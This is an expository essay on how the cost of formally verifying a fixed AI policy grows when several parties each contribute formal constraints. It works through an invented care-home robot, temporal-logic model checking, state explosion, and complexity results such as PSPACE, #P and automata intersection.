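# The cost of verifying one AI policy against many stakeholders' formal constraints

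## The checking problem and where its cost comes from

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers and makers of aircraft controllers already use it. Verification gets more complicated when one system serves parties who want different things from it. A care-home robot, for example, is subject to the requirements of the residents, the staff, the building's insurer and the regulator, and each party may ask for a proof of its own requirement. A requirement written in a formal language with an exact meaning is called a constraint. The parties share one policy, the fixed rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and this policy has to satisfy all of their constraints together, which is called their conjunction. How fast the work grows with each new party depends a good deal on the kind of constraint that party brings.

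In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. They use "safety" broadly, for whatever requirements matter most, so it covers a nurse's deadline as well as a ban on collisions. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and regard only levels 8 and up as strong. Level 8 means testing with a known bound on how much of the state space remains uncovered. Level 9 means an upper bound, certain to hold in the model, on the probability of failure. An ordinary proof is the case where that bound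 is zero.

The framework allows many specifications at once. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. A conjunction of the parties' constraints is stricter, because no party's constraint can override another's.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59m programme along these lines, which ends in 2027. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in late 2025 because it expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18m to proof tools, judges timely international agreement on proof-checking "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight cybersecurity projects with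 £22m between them.

### A constructed example: the care-home robot

This example is invented, and its numbers are only for comparing costs. A robot works in a care home, four parties each contribute one constraint, and the robot and its surroundings can reach 10,000 states. The robot resembles the household robot that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, which fetches and tidies for people who need support at home and must move safely around them.

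| Party | Constraint | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The camera is never on in the bedroom without consent | Each state by itself |
| Nurse | The robot answers every call within 5 steps | The order of events in a run |
| Insurer | The probability of a collision within 1,000 steps is at most 1% | All runs, weighted by probability |
| Regulator | Residents who differ only in ability to pay receive the same treatment | Comparisons between runs |

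A run is one complete sequence of states that the system can produce. The resident and the nurse can each show a violation with a single run. The insurer cannot, because one collision is compatible with a 1% collision probability. The regulator needs at least two runs to show a violation.

### Fixing the policy

A world model by itself does not determine what happens. It only gives the consequences of each possible action. In a common form, the Markov decision process, it contains for every state *s* and action *a* the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A policy π supplies the missing piece, the probability π(a | s) of taking action *a* in state *s*. Averaging over the actions removes the choice:

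P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Plugging the policy into the world model gives the closed system, a Markov chain that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. If the policy has a memory, the memory's contents become part of the state. The insurer needs the probabilities, but the resident and the nurse care only about what is possible. For them, a checker can discard the probabilities and keep only the steps whose probability is above zero. The result is a transition system.

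We rarely have reliable probabilities for what people will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people with nondeterminism. The model lists a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to validate the specification for every one. Fixing the policy still removes the robot's choices but leaves the residents' choices open, so the insurer's 1% requirement must hold even for the worst choices the residents could make. The care-home example avoids this complication by giving everything a probability.

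Fixing the policy is a restriction, because a robot that keeps learning, like the household robot with "continuous learning mechanisms" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has a new policy, and hence a new closed system, after each update. But it also makes neural networks easier to handle. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Checking the care-home robot doesn't require reasoning about the parameters, because it is enough to record what the network does in each of 10,000 states. This works only because the world model maps every possible camera image to one of those states, and someone has to justify that mapping.

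Checking a given policy is also a different problem from finding one. With two actions available in each of 10,000 states, there are 2^10,000 ways to assign an action to every state. Good algorithms do not try them all, and they find a best policy for a single probability target quite efficiently. The search is harder with several parties, because a policy that suits the nurse (rush into the bedroom, camera on) may be useless to the resident, and one that suits the resident may be too slow for the nurse. Even if there is a good policy for each, there may be none that is good for both. Once the policy is fixed, there is one closed system, and each party's question about it has a definite answer. That answer applies only to the policy being checked, so if it is "no", a better policy may still exist.

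### Does the world model match the world?

The main objection to the framework is that a proof is only as good as its world model. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough, and would prefer that the effort go into analyzing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, that a world model makes them explicit, and that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved to satisfy its specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over the insurer's 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 leaves a guarantee of about 37%. A rate of one in 100,000 leaves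 99%, and the missing 1% is already all the risk the insurer allows. Engineers also cannot read ε off a model's accuracy score. Yu's (2026) survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. The defenders seem right that testing has the same weakness, and the critic seems right that a proof does not fix it. Making proofs easier does not reduce the work of validating the model.

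### Five kinds of cost

"The cost of verification" lumps together expenses that fall on different people and grow at different rates.

Writing the constraints formally is mostly human work. To formalize "without consent", someone has to decide whether consent expires overnight and who may give it for a resident with dementia. "The same treatment" is harder, because the regulator has to choose which of the robot's actions count and whether a delay of one step matters. Ammann expects this work to become more important as machines take over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to read carefully. The relevant knowledge is often tacit or spread over several parties. The need for this human work also influenced Amazon's tools for checking cloud access policies, which are the rules on who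 may open which data. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints, though each new constraint also has to use words like "bedroom" and "call" in the same sense as the others.

The parties can share the work of building the world model, up to a point. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a model need not be complete, only detailed enough to express the specifications. It must still contain every fact that any party's specification refers to. A model built for the insurer alone would include furniture and walking speeds but would not need to record who can pay, and without that fact the regulator's constraint cannot be stated. Engineers can write models by hand for environments that are simple or under their control. For more complex environments, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers having language models write the models as probabilistic programs, and *Foundation World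 Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic one for the verifier. The second proposal is a research vision, supported by results on its individual components.

The next step is to search for a proof or a violation. For small finite systems, a program does this by visiting states, and a laptop can visit 10,000 of them in seconds at most. Larger systems have needed experts. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees impose "a very high burden" even for relatively simple properties of software, and Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. Both hope that AI will do most of this work. Having many constraints also adds the most mathematical difficulty at this step.

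Checking the result usually takes much less work. Suppose the verifier gives the resident an invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state, that no step leaves, and that includes no state with an unauthorised camera. The resident can confirm this with their own program in a single pass over the states, without trusting the verifier. Such evidence is called a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack and checking it to recognising the needle, and they point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. However, Ammann notes that a party that did not take part in the verification also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question and not some other one.

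Proofs need maintenance when a constraint or the policy changes. If the nurse shortens her deadline from 5 steps to 4, the other three proofs still hold, but if the manufacturer updates the policy, all four may no longer hold. Ammann's plan for ARIA's tools includes incremental checking, so that the tools don't have to re-check the whole database when a fact is added, but in May 2026 this was still a design goal. The world model also needs maintenance, and Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to be able to monitor it while the system runs, so that they notice when its assumptions no longer hold.

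### Monitors, products and state explosion

A checker can test the resident's constraint without memory, by checking in each state whether the camera is on where it should not be. The nurse's constraint requires memory, because whether an open call violates it depends on when the call began. The standard solution is a monitor, a small automaton that reads a run step by step and records whether the constraint is still satisfied.

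The nurse's monitor has 7 states if the world model allows only one open call at a time. One state means "no open call". Five more represent an open call that has waited 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. If the robot has still not answered at the fifth step, the monitor enters its last state, "failed", and stays there.

The checker now runs the closed system and the monitor side by side as one combined system, called their product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the closed system with a state of the monitor, so there are at most 10,000 × 7 = 70,000 states. Because the monitor is deterministic, each run of the closed system corresponds to exactly one run of the product. The robot therefore misses a deadline on some run exactly when the product can reach a pair whose monitor state is "failed". This means a computer can check a property of the robot's history by listing the reachable states.

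When several monitors go into the same product, their sizes multiply, a problem known as state explosion. Two monitors with 7 states each give up to 490,000 combinations, three give up to 3.4 million, and ten give up to about 2.8 trillion. Ten separate products, one for each monitor, would have 700,000 states in all. The large figures are upper limits, and real products often stay well below them. For example, two monitors that track the same call bell will mostly change state together, so few of their combinations ever occur. Monitors that track unrelated events can come close to the limit.

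World models grow exponentially for the same reason. Fourteen independent yes/no facts, such as whether the door is open or the call bell is ringing, make 16,384 states, which is more than the whole care home example has. Each further fact doubles the number. The regulator's constraint can square the number of states because it compares two runs. To check it, a checker can run two copies of the closed system together, which gives up to 100 million pairs of states before any monitor is added.

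### PSPACE and #P

Computer scientists classify such questions by how the resources an algorithm needs to solve them grow with the size of the input. Two of these complexity classes are relevant here.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. Searching a product of monitors is a typical case. A product of ten monitors has trillions of positions, but a program can record any one of them with eleven small numbers, one for the closed system and one for each monitor. It can search the product while storing only a short list of positions at a time, although it has to visit the same positions repeatedly. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. Every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that a fast one is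 impossible.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is about counting. Take a formula over yes/no variables. Whether any setting of the variables makes it true is one question, and how many settings do so is another, often much harder. The second belongs to #P. Probabilities lead straight to it: if the robot's day depended on 40 fair coin flips, the chance of a collision would be the number of bad outcomes divided by 2^40, and to compute it exactly is to count them. Counting can be hard even where finding a single example is easy, so an insurer may face a harder problem than a resident who worries about the same event and only asks whether it can happen.

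The labels PSPACE and #P measure difficulty against the size of the input, so they depend on how the system is described. If the input is a table of all 10,000 states and their transitions, the resident's check takes one pass over the table, and the nurse's is a search of at most 70,000 pairs. The insurer's takes 1,000 rounds, in each of which every state's collision probability becomes the average of its successors' values from the previous round. None of these checks is hard in the sense of either label. However, engineers rarely write such tables. They describe the system's parts, and the states are the possible combinations of those parts. A one-page description with thirty yes/no facts can define a table with a billion rows.

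## When many constraints can be checked one at a time

The resident's constraint and the nurse's constraint each divide runs into acceptable and unacceptable, and the closed system satisfies a constraint if every run it can produce is acceptable. Constraints of this form are run-by-run constraints, and a closed system satisfies a conjunction of them exactly when it satisfies each one separately.

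The proof takes a few lines. Let R be the set of runs that the closed system can produce, and let A_i be the set of runs that party i accepts. The system satisfies party i's constraint when R ⊆ A_i. A run satisfies all k constraints when it lies in every A_i, so the system satisfies the conjunction when

R ⊆ A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_k

If R lies inside the intersection of the sets A_i, then R lies inside each A_i, because the intersection does. Conversely, if R lies inside each A_i, then every run in R belongs to all of them, and so to the intersection.

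*Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) proves the rule for hardware properties that each state either meets or breaks. In the proof, any run that violates the conjunction of the properties has a first state in which the conjunction fails, and at least one of the individual properties must fail in that state.

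The proof requires the same R in every check. If one verifier proves that the policy satisfies the resident's constraint in a model where the bedroom door is always open, and another proves that it satisfies the nurse's in a model where the door can be shut, the two results together do not prove that the policy satisfies both.

The insurer's and the regulator's constraints are not run-by-run, so the argument about sets of runs does not cover them. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, says that requirements like the regulator's need an analysis of how several runs relate to each other. But with the policy fixed, each of these two constraints is still a yes-or-no question about one closed system, and a verifier can answer it without considering the other parties' constraints. Separate checks stop being enough only when a single probability or a single "there is"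 covers several parties' constraints at once.

### The nurse's constraint in temporal logic

Engineers often write run-by-run constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula starts from facts that are true or false in each state, such as *call* (a resident has just rung) and *answer* (the robot answers). It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to time. X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q, "p until q", means that q holds now or later and that p holds at every step before then. Two abbreviations are built on "until": F p says that p holds eventually, and G p that p holds from now on. The nurse's constraint becomes

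G(call → X(answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X answer)))))

At every step, if a call begins, the robot answers one step later, or two, and so on up to five.

A nurse could also ask for an answer without setting a deadline. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* gives the formula G(request → (request U grant)), under which every request stays in place until the system eventually grants it. No finite run can violate the "eventually" part, since the grant might still come at the next step, so a monitor with a "failed" state cannot check it. LTL checkers instead use automata that read infinite runs and accept a run if it passes through certain states infinitely often. The splitting rule covers such constraints too, because its proof does not depend on how a party decides which runs to accept.

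Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, build on the fact that any temporal formula can be turned into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. To check a formula φ, the verifier builds an automaton for "not φ", which accepts the violations, and searches the product of this automaton and the closed system for an accepted run. Such a run is a counterexample. If there is none, the system satisfies φ. Negating the formula first avoids the risk of a second exponential blowup from building the automaton for φ and then complementing it.

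The automaton for a formula of length |φ| has up to 2^O(|φ|) states, so for a closed system M the whole check takes time

O(|M| · 2^O(|φ|))

Vardi credits this bound to Lichtenstein and Pnueli (1985), Sistla and Clarke (1985), and his own paper with Wolper. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. If the model is fixed and only the formula grows, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Vardi notes that researchers consider the bound reasonable because specifications are usually short. This reasoning is weaker with many parties, because the conjunction of their formulas is long even though each formula may be short.

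### Sums and products

Suppose twenty parties each contribute a formula of length 10, and read the bound simply as model size times 2^length. Twenty separate checks then take 20 × 2^10 = 20,480 times as many steps as the size of the model. For a model with 10,000 states, that is about 205 million steps, which a laptop can handle. Joining the twenty formulas with "and" makes one formula of length about 200, and the factor becomes 2^200, or roughly 1.6 × 10^60.

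This second figure assumes a verifier that uses nothing about the formula except its length. A better verifier can use the fact that the constraints are joined by "and". A run violates a conjunction if it violates any one part, so the automaton for violations can guess which part at the start and track only that one. In Vardi's construction, an automaton that accepts whatever either of two automata accepts has the sum of their states, while one that accepts only what both accept needs the product. The twenty violation automata therefore combine into one with at most 20,480 states, and a single joint check takes about as much computation as the separate checks.

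Even 2^10 states per formula is a worst case. The nurse's formula contains 17 symbols, counting each operator and each fact, so its worst case is 2^17, or 131,072 states, but her monitor has only 7.

With monitors, the gap between separate and joint checking looks like this for twenty constraints, each with a 7-state monitor, on the 10,000-state closed system:

| Method | Calculation | Product states, at most |
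|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate products | 20 × 7 × 10,000 | 1.4 million |
| One product with all twenty monitors | 7^20 × 10,000 | about 8 × 10^20 |

The joint figure is again only an upper limit. Suppose each of the twenty monitors watches the call bell of a different room, and the world model allows only one open call at a time in the building. Then either all twenty monitors are idle or one is in one of its five waiting states, which makes 1 + 20 × 5 = 101 combinations. If the search stops at the first failure, the joint product has at most about 1.01 million states, fewer than the 1.2 million in the separate products when their "failed" states are also left out.

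Separate checking takes a predictable amount of work because each new party adds one check. Joint checking may take less work, but the number of parties doesn't guarantee that.

### What breaks the splitting rule

The rule works because "every run satisfies A and B" means the same as "every run satisfies A, and every run satisfies B". It stops working when the requirement uses "some" instead of "every", when it uses "or" instead of "and", or when it attaches a number to the combination.

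The first case is a party that wants to know whether a good outcome is possible at all. The manufacturer may ask whether the robot can both finish the laundry and recharge fully before evening on the same run. Suppose the system has only two runs. On one, the robot finishes the laundry but its battery is half empty. On the other, it recharges fully but leaves the laundry unfinished. Each run satisfies one wish, but neither satisfies both.

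Probability limits cause a similar problem if one limit applies to the conjunction. Suppose the system has 100 equally likely runs, one with a collision and a different one with a late answer. "No collision" and "no late answer" each hold with probability 99%, but they hold together with probability 98%, so a 99% requirement for the pair fails even though each half passes. The insurer's actual constraint is unaffected because it limits only collisions.

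When constraints are joined by "or", separate checks can fail even though the requirement holds. Suppose that on every run the robot must either answer the call within 5 steps or page a member of staff. On one run it answers at step 3 and pages nobody. On the other it is stuck behind a bed and pages a nurse. Both runs obey the rule, but "every run has an answer in time" is false because of the second run, and "every run has a page" is false because of the first. The verifier has to follow both alternatives at once, because a violation now means that both have failed on the same run. The automaton for violations must therefore be a product, and for twenty alternatives of length 10 the general construction can reach (2^10)^20 = 2^200 states.

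The last exception arises when nobody has chosen a policy yet. If the robot can reach a bedroom within 5 steps only with its camera on, and the resident there has not consented, one policy satisfies the nurse and another satisfies the resident, but none satisfies both. The splitting rule fails for the same reason as in the laundry example, with "some policy" in place of "some run". Vardi reports a common criticism that verification comes after the money has been spent on development, and that it would be better to derive a correct program from the specification in the first place. With many parties, deriving a policy this way means giving up the splitting rule during the search, though a designer can still use the rule to check whatever policy the search produces.

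With "or", a party that relies on separate checks may reject an acceptable policy. In the other three cases, every separate check can pass even though the joint requirement fails, which is the more dangerous mistake. The joint questions can also be much harder to decide than any of their parts.

### What separate checking does not save

Under the splitting rule, separate answers are enough, but finding them separately may not take the least computation. Each of twenty separate searches generates the steps of the same 10,000-state system again, without reusing any results from the others.

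For large systems, verifiers usually look for an invariant instead of listing states, and checking each constraint separately can then take more work. A condition that every step preserves is easy to prove by induction, but one party's constraint often lacks this property by itself. Suppose the resident's constraint is that the camera is off in the bedroom, and a visitor's constraint is that it is off in the corridor outside. A state in which the robot stands in the corridor with the camera on satisfies the resident's constraint, but one step later the robot may be in the bedroom, still filming. Induction on the resident's constraint alone therefore fails, even if the robot never reaches that state. If the robot never turns the camera on while entering the bedroom, adding the visitor's constraint makes the induction work because it rules out that state. A verifier that checks only the resident's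 constraint has to find the corridor condition itself. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as a paradox that a stronger property can be easier to prove than a weaker one.

They avoid this by letting each separate proof assume that all the other properties hold. This is sound for properties of this kind, despite its apparent circularity. If any property failed, there would be a first moment of failure. Every assumption would have held until then, so a property that failed at that moment would also fail its own check. If every property passes its check, there can be no such moment.

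Goldberg and colleagues compared this form of separate checking with joint checking on hardware designs from model-checking competitions. On one design, they tried 100 of its 13,784 properties. The joint check settled none in 10 hours, while the separate checks settled all but three in 3,167 seconds. They explain that each property may depend on a small part of a design, whereas the conjunction depends on a large part. On another design, joint checking was faster. It settled 500 properties in 717 seconds, while the separate checks took 3,265 seconds and left one open. Joint checking also did slightly better overall on eight designs where all the properties were true. These results do not contradict the sums above, because the properties concern single states, which left no monitors to multiply, and the tools did not list states one by one.

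The separate checks in these experiments also reused facts that earlier proofs had established. With this reuse, Goldberg and colleagues fully verified a design with 630 properties in 1.9 hours; without it, 505 of the properties were still unsettled after 10 hours. For a design with 340 properties, turning reuse off increased the time from 746 seconds to 2.7 hours. The exception was a design with only five properties, where the checks did better without reuse. With hundreds of constraints, then, much of the advantage of separate checking may depend on sharing facts between checks.

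The trade-off remains. In *MPBMC*, Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the same two extremes: checking properties separately repeats work, while checking them all together lets hard properties delay the rest. In one of their examples, the solver accumulated more learned facts when checking a randomly chosen group of properties together than it did for any one of them alone. Learned facts that are useful to only one property slow the solver down.

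Separate checks can run at the same time. Goldberg and colleagues picked nine properties at random from a design with 10,789 and proved each one independently, with the others as assumptions. The slowest took 7.7 seconds. They point out that if the rest are as easy, a separate processor for each property would finish the whole design in seconds. But the full set isn't verified until the slowest check finishes. In the experiment with 100 properties, the three that were never settled each ran up to a limit of about 0.3 hours, and they account for most of the 3,167 seconds.

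The care home's checks have the same imbalance. The regulator's check may have to visit 100 million pairs, while the other three need about 10 million steps in total, nearly all for the insurer's check. If every step takes about the same time, running the four checks in parallel on four computers reduces the wait from about 110 million steps to 100 million.

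## Joint questions that are hard even when every single check is easy

We can use the splitting rule to check whether every run is acceptable to every party. An insurer might also want to know how bad a single day can get, such as whether the robot can fail twenty parties in the same run. As with the laundry and the battery, a separate search for each party cannot settle this, because each search may find a failure on a different run.

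### One run for all monitors

This is the intersection problem for finite automata, which is to decide whether there is an input that all k given automata accept. Here a monitor accepts a run if the run leaves the monitor in its "failed" state, and the closed system can serve as one more automaton that accepts only the runs it can produce. With one automaton, the problem can be solved by searching that automaton's states. With no limit on the number of automata, it is PSPACE-complete, a result that Wehar (2025) credits to Kozen (1977) in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*.

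The proof uses the automata to check a log of the steps of a program that runs on n bits of memory. Each entry gives the current line of the program, the memory cell in use, the bit read there, the bit written back and the next line. One automaton checks that the entries follow the program and that the last one ends in "yes". Each memory cell also has its own automaton, with the states "holds 0", "holds 1" and "failed", which changes state only on entries about that cell. It fails if the bit read differs from the stored bit, and otherwise stores the bit written back. A log that all n + 1 automata accept is a correct record of a computation that ends in "yes", so such a log exists exactly when the program can answer "yes". Every problem in PSPACE can be put in this form, so a fast method for the intersection problem would solve all of them fast. In Wehar's version, the log is in binary and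 the automata need about log n states.

A memory cell's automaton is easy to satisfy by itself, because it accepts any log that has no entries for its cell. But a log that all the automata accept can be very long. If the program counts up until all 40 of its memory bits are 1, the only correct log has more than a trillion entries.

Known algorithms search the product, which has up to n^k states for k automata with n states each. The number of states can't be reduced in general, because for some pairs of n-state automata, every automaton that accepts exactly their common inputs has at least n² states, as Chistikov and Rino (2026) recall in *Intersecting Dense Automata*. Their construction reduces the number of transitions instead. The usual product moves all the automata at once, so it needs a transition for every combination of their moves. In the new construction, one automaton reads the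 next event and the others then follow in turn. For two automata with 1,000 states each and a transition between every two states, this replaces 10^12 transitions per event with about 2 × 10^9. Deterministic monitors gain nothing, because they have only one transition per state and event.

### Why the product is hard to avoid

PSPACE-completeness does not determine how fast the running time must grow for a fixed number of automata, such as two or five. For that, researchers rely on conjectures such as the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). It concerns formulas made of clauses, each of which joins yes/no variables or their negations with "or". Roughly, SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can be much faster than trying all 2^N settings of a formula's N variables to check whether any setting makes every clause true.

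*A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation* (2024) applies the hypothesis to two automata. One way to build the reduction, for a formula with 40 variables, is to use inputs that list a setting of all 40, then mark each clause with the half of the variables that makes it true. One automaton stores the first 20 variables and checks the clauses marked with the first half. The other does the same for the second half. They accept a common input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Each automaton needs about 2^20 states (a million), times a modest factor for tracking its position in the input. An intersection algorithm that took time n^1.9 instead of n² would then decide such formulas with N variables in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH rules out.

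Wehar showed earlier that, for any fixed number k of automata, an algorithm running in time n^(k−ε), for any ε > 0, would refute SETH. Chistikov and Rino add a bound based on cliques, which are groups of vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another. In their example, the input is a list of four vertices. One automaton checks that the first vertex has an edge to each of the others, a second checks the second vertex against the later ones, and a third checks the last two. The three automata accept a common input exactly when the graph has a clique of four. They conclude that their algorithm is close to the best possible, unless someone finds a much faster way to detect cliques or uses fast matrix multiplication. If one of the machines has a stack, as a program with recursive calls does, the known algorithms take on the order of n^(3k) time, and *Pushdown Model Checking Above the Cubic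 Bottleneck* (2026) derives a matching conditional bound.

These bounds all depend on conjectures. Without any, Wehar proves only that the general problem needs nearly quadratic time in the size of the input, which is far less than exponential. So we have good reason to expect, but no proof, that the worst case takes as long as checking the full product. Particular sets of monitors can take much less time, like the twenty call-bell monitors that had only 101 combinations between them.

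### Clauses over random bits

Probabilities can make a joint question hard even when every run is very short. Suppose the robot has n optional chores and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to do it today. Each party demands one clause over three different chores, such as "the robot waters the plants, or airs the lounge, or leaves the laundry". A clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of its three coin tosses, so each party can immediately see that its own demand holds with probability 7/8.

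The probability that all the clauses hold is the number of settings that satisfy them all, divided by 2^n. Take five bits and three parties:

- x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3
- ¬x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5
- x1 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5

Each clause excludes 4 of the 32 settings. The only overlap is the setting in which only x4 is true, which the first and third clauses both exclude. The three clauses together therefore exclude 11 settings and leave 21, which gives a joint probability of 21/32, or 65.6%. Multiplying the three clauses' separate probabilities of 7/8 would give 67.0%, because that calculation treats the clauses as independent. Correcting for every overlap among k clauses in this way takes up to 2^k terms.

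No known method avoids exponential work in general. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) cites Valiant's proof that counting the satisfying settings is #P-complete even if every clause has only two variables. To turn such clauses into demands over three bits, we can replace each clause a ∨ b with the two clauses a ∨ b ∨ y and a ∨ b ∨ ¬y, where y is a new coin that appears nowhere else. The pair is true exactly when a ∨ b is true, whichever way y falls, so the joint probability does not change. Anyone who could compute that probability could get Valiant's count by multiplying it by 2^n, where n is the original number of variables.

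Even deciding whether the probability is above zero requires solving 3SAT, which is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

Parties may only need to know whether the joint probability reaches some threshold, which can be much easier than computing it. For clauses of bounded length and any fixed threshold, Akmal and Williams give an algorithm that decides this in linear time. For example, suppose each clause has three bits and the threshold is 50%. Clauses that share no bits are independent, so six of them reduce the joint probability to at most (7/8)^6, or 45%, and the answer is no. If no six such clauses exist, collecting clauses that share no bits until no more can be added gives at most five clauses, with at most 15 bits in total. Every other clause contains at least one of those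 bits, so trying all of their settings, at most 32,768, leaves clauses with at most two bits each. Counting is still hard for those, so the full algorithm needs further steps.

Small changes to the problem can make it hard. If the clauses may have four bits and the question is whether the probability is *more than* 50%, the problem is NP-complete. Adding a single clause of unlimited length to the three-bit clauses makes the "at least 50%" question NP-hard, so the shortcut could stop working if one party's demand mentions every chore. When the exact joint probability is too hard to compute, the parties can still bound it using the separate probabilities.

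### Could any policy satisfy everyone?

Before anyone has built a policy, the parties may ask whether their constraints are compatible. The weaker form of this question, satisfiability, is whether at least one conceivable run satisfies all the formulas. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that for linear temporal logic this problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formulas use, as *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) recounts. The harder case can be understood through the example of the computer's log, where short formulas can replace each memory cell's automaton. One such formula is "after a step writes 1 to cell 5, the next step that uses cell 5 reads 1". Each formula is easy to satisfy alone, but a run that satisfies all of them must record a correct computation.

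Realizability is stricter because it requires a policy that produces only satisfying runs, whatever the residents do. Suppose again that the robot can reach a bedroom within 5 steps only with its camera on. The resident's and the nurse's constraints are jointly satisfiable, since a day with no calls satisfies both, but they are not realizable, because a resident can call and refuse consent.

Pnueli and Rosner posed this problem for temporal logic in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989), and it is complete for doubly exponential time. A verifier can use automata that guess what comes later in a run, but a policy has to act before the residents' next moves are known. The classical algorithm therefore converts the formula into a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the guessing kind and doubly exponential in the formula's length. For a formula of length 10,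 2^10 is 1,024, while 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

The chores show how much depends on who controls the bits. The parties' clauses are the same in every row of this table, and each has three bits:

| Who sets the bits | Joint question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Can it satisfy every clause? | NP-complete |
| Fair coins | What is the probability that every clause holds? | #P-hard |
| The robot sets some, then coins set the rest | Can the robot make this probability at least 50%? | NP-complete |
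| The residents and the robot, taking turns | Can the robot always satisfy every clause? | PSPACE-complete |

The third row is a result of Akmal and Williams, and it depends on the clauses being short. For clauses of any length, the problem belongs with the harder planning problems that Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk analyse in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. In their setting, a random world is described compactly and the goal is a set of facts that must all be true together. Deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal with high enough probability is complete for PP, a class of yes/no problems closely related to the counting class #P. Deciding whether any good enough sequence exists is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems where one can guess a solution but needs a PP computation to check it. Fixing the policy removes the need to guess, but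 the check still requires a PP computation.

If a fixed policy passes every party's separate check on run-by-run constraints, then any run of the closed system satisfies all of those constraints, so they are jointly satisfiable. The policy also shows that they are realizable in this world model, so nobody has to solve the doubly exponential problem first. A single run cannot confirm the insurer's and the regulator's constraints, but a policy that passes those checks too shows that all four constraints are compatible.

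This argument holds only if the closed system has at least one run. If a mistake in the world model leaves it with none, every check passes, even when one party requires the camera to be always on and another requires it to be always off. If a check fails, either the constraints conflict or only this policy is at fault, and tools that look for conflicts can help tell which.

### What softens the worst case

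The product is manageable if the number of parties is small and fixed. But each additional party raises the exponent in n^k by one, which is a problem if the monitors are large.

Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar (2021), in *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness*, identify which limits keep the exponent fixed as the input grows. Limiting both the number of automata and the number of states in each is enough, because the whole product is then small. Limiting the number of states and the number of kinds of event is also enough, even for many automata, because there is a limited number of different automata of that size and the rest must be duplicates. With 3 states and 2 kinds of event, there are at most 17,496. With 7 states and still 2 kinds of event, there are up to about 6 × 10^14, so this guarantee has little practical value for monitors like the nurse's. If the order of events makes no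 difference to any monitor, the problem falls from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

Small monitors alone do not make the joint question easy. Suppose the robot may make five stops on its night round, and each resident wants at least one stop within earshot of her room. A monitor with two states, "not yet" and "done", can track each wish. Deciding whether five stops can satisfy everyone is an instance of the dominating set problem, which is NP-complete when the number of stops is part of the input. Fernau and colleagues trace the hardness of two-state automata to Wareham's reduction from this problem. A larger building has more possible stopping places, and so more event types.

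For the random bits, having clauses that share few variables helps most. Take x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 and x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5. There are 3 ways to satisfy the first clause with x3 false and 4 with x3 true. Because the clauses share only x3, these two totals are all we need from the first clause to count the ways to satisfy both. There are 11 with x5 false and 14 with x5 true, so 25 of the 32 settings work. A chain of 100 such clauses has 201 bits and 2^201 settings, but a program can count the satisfying ones by updating two totals 100 times.

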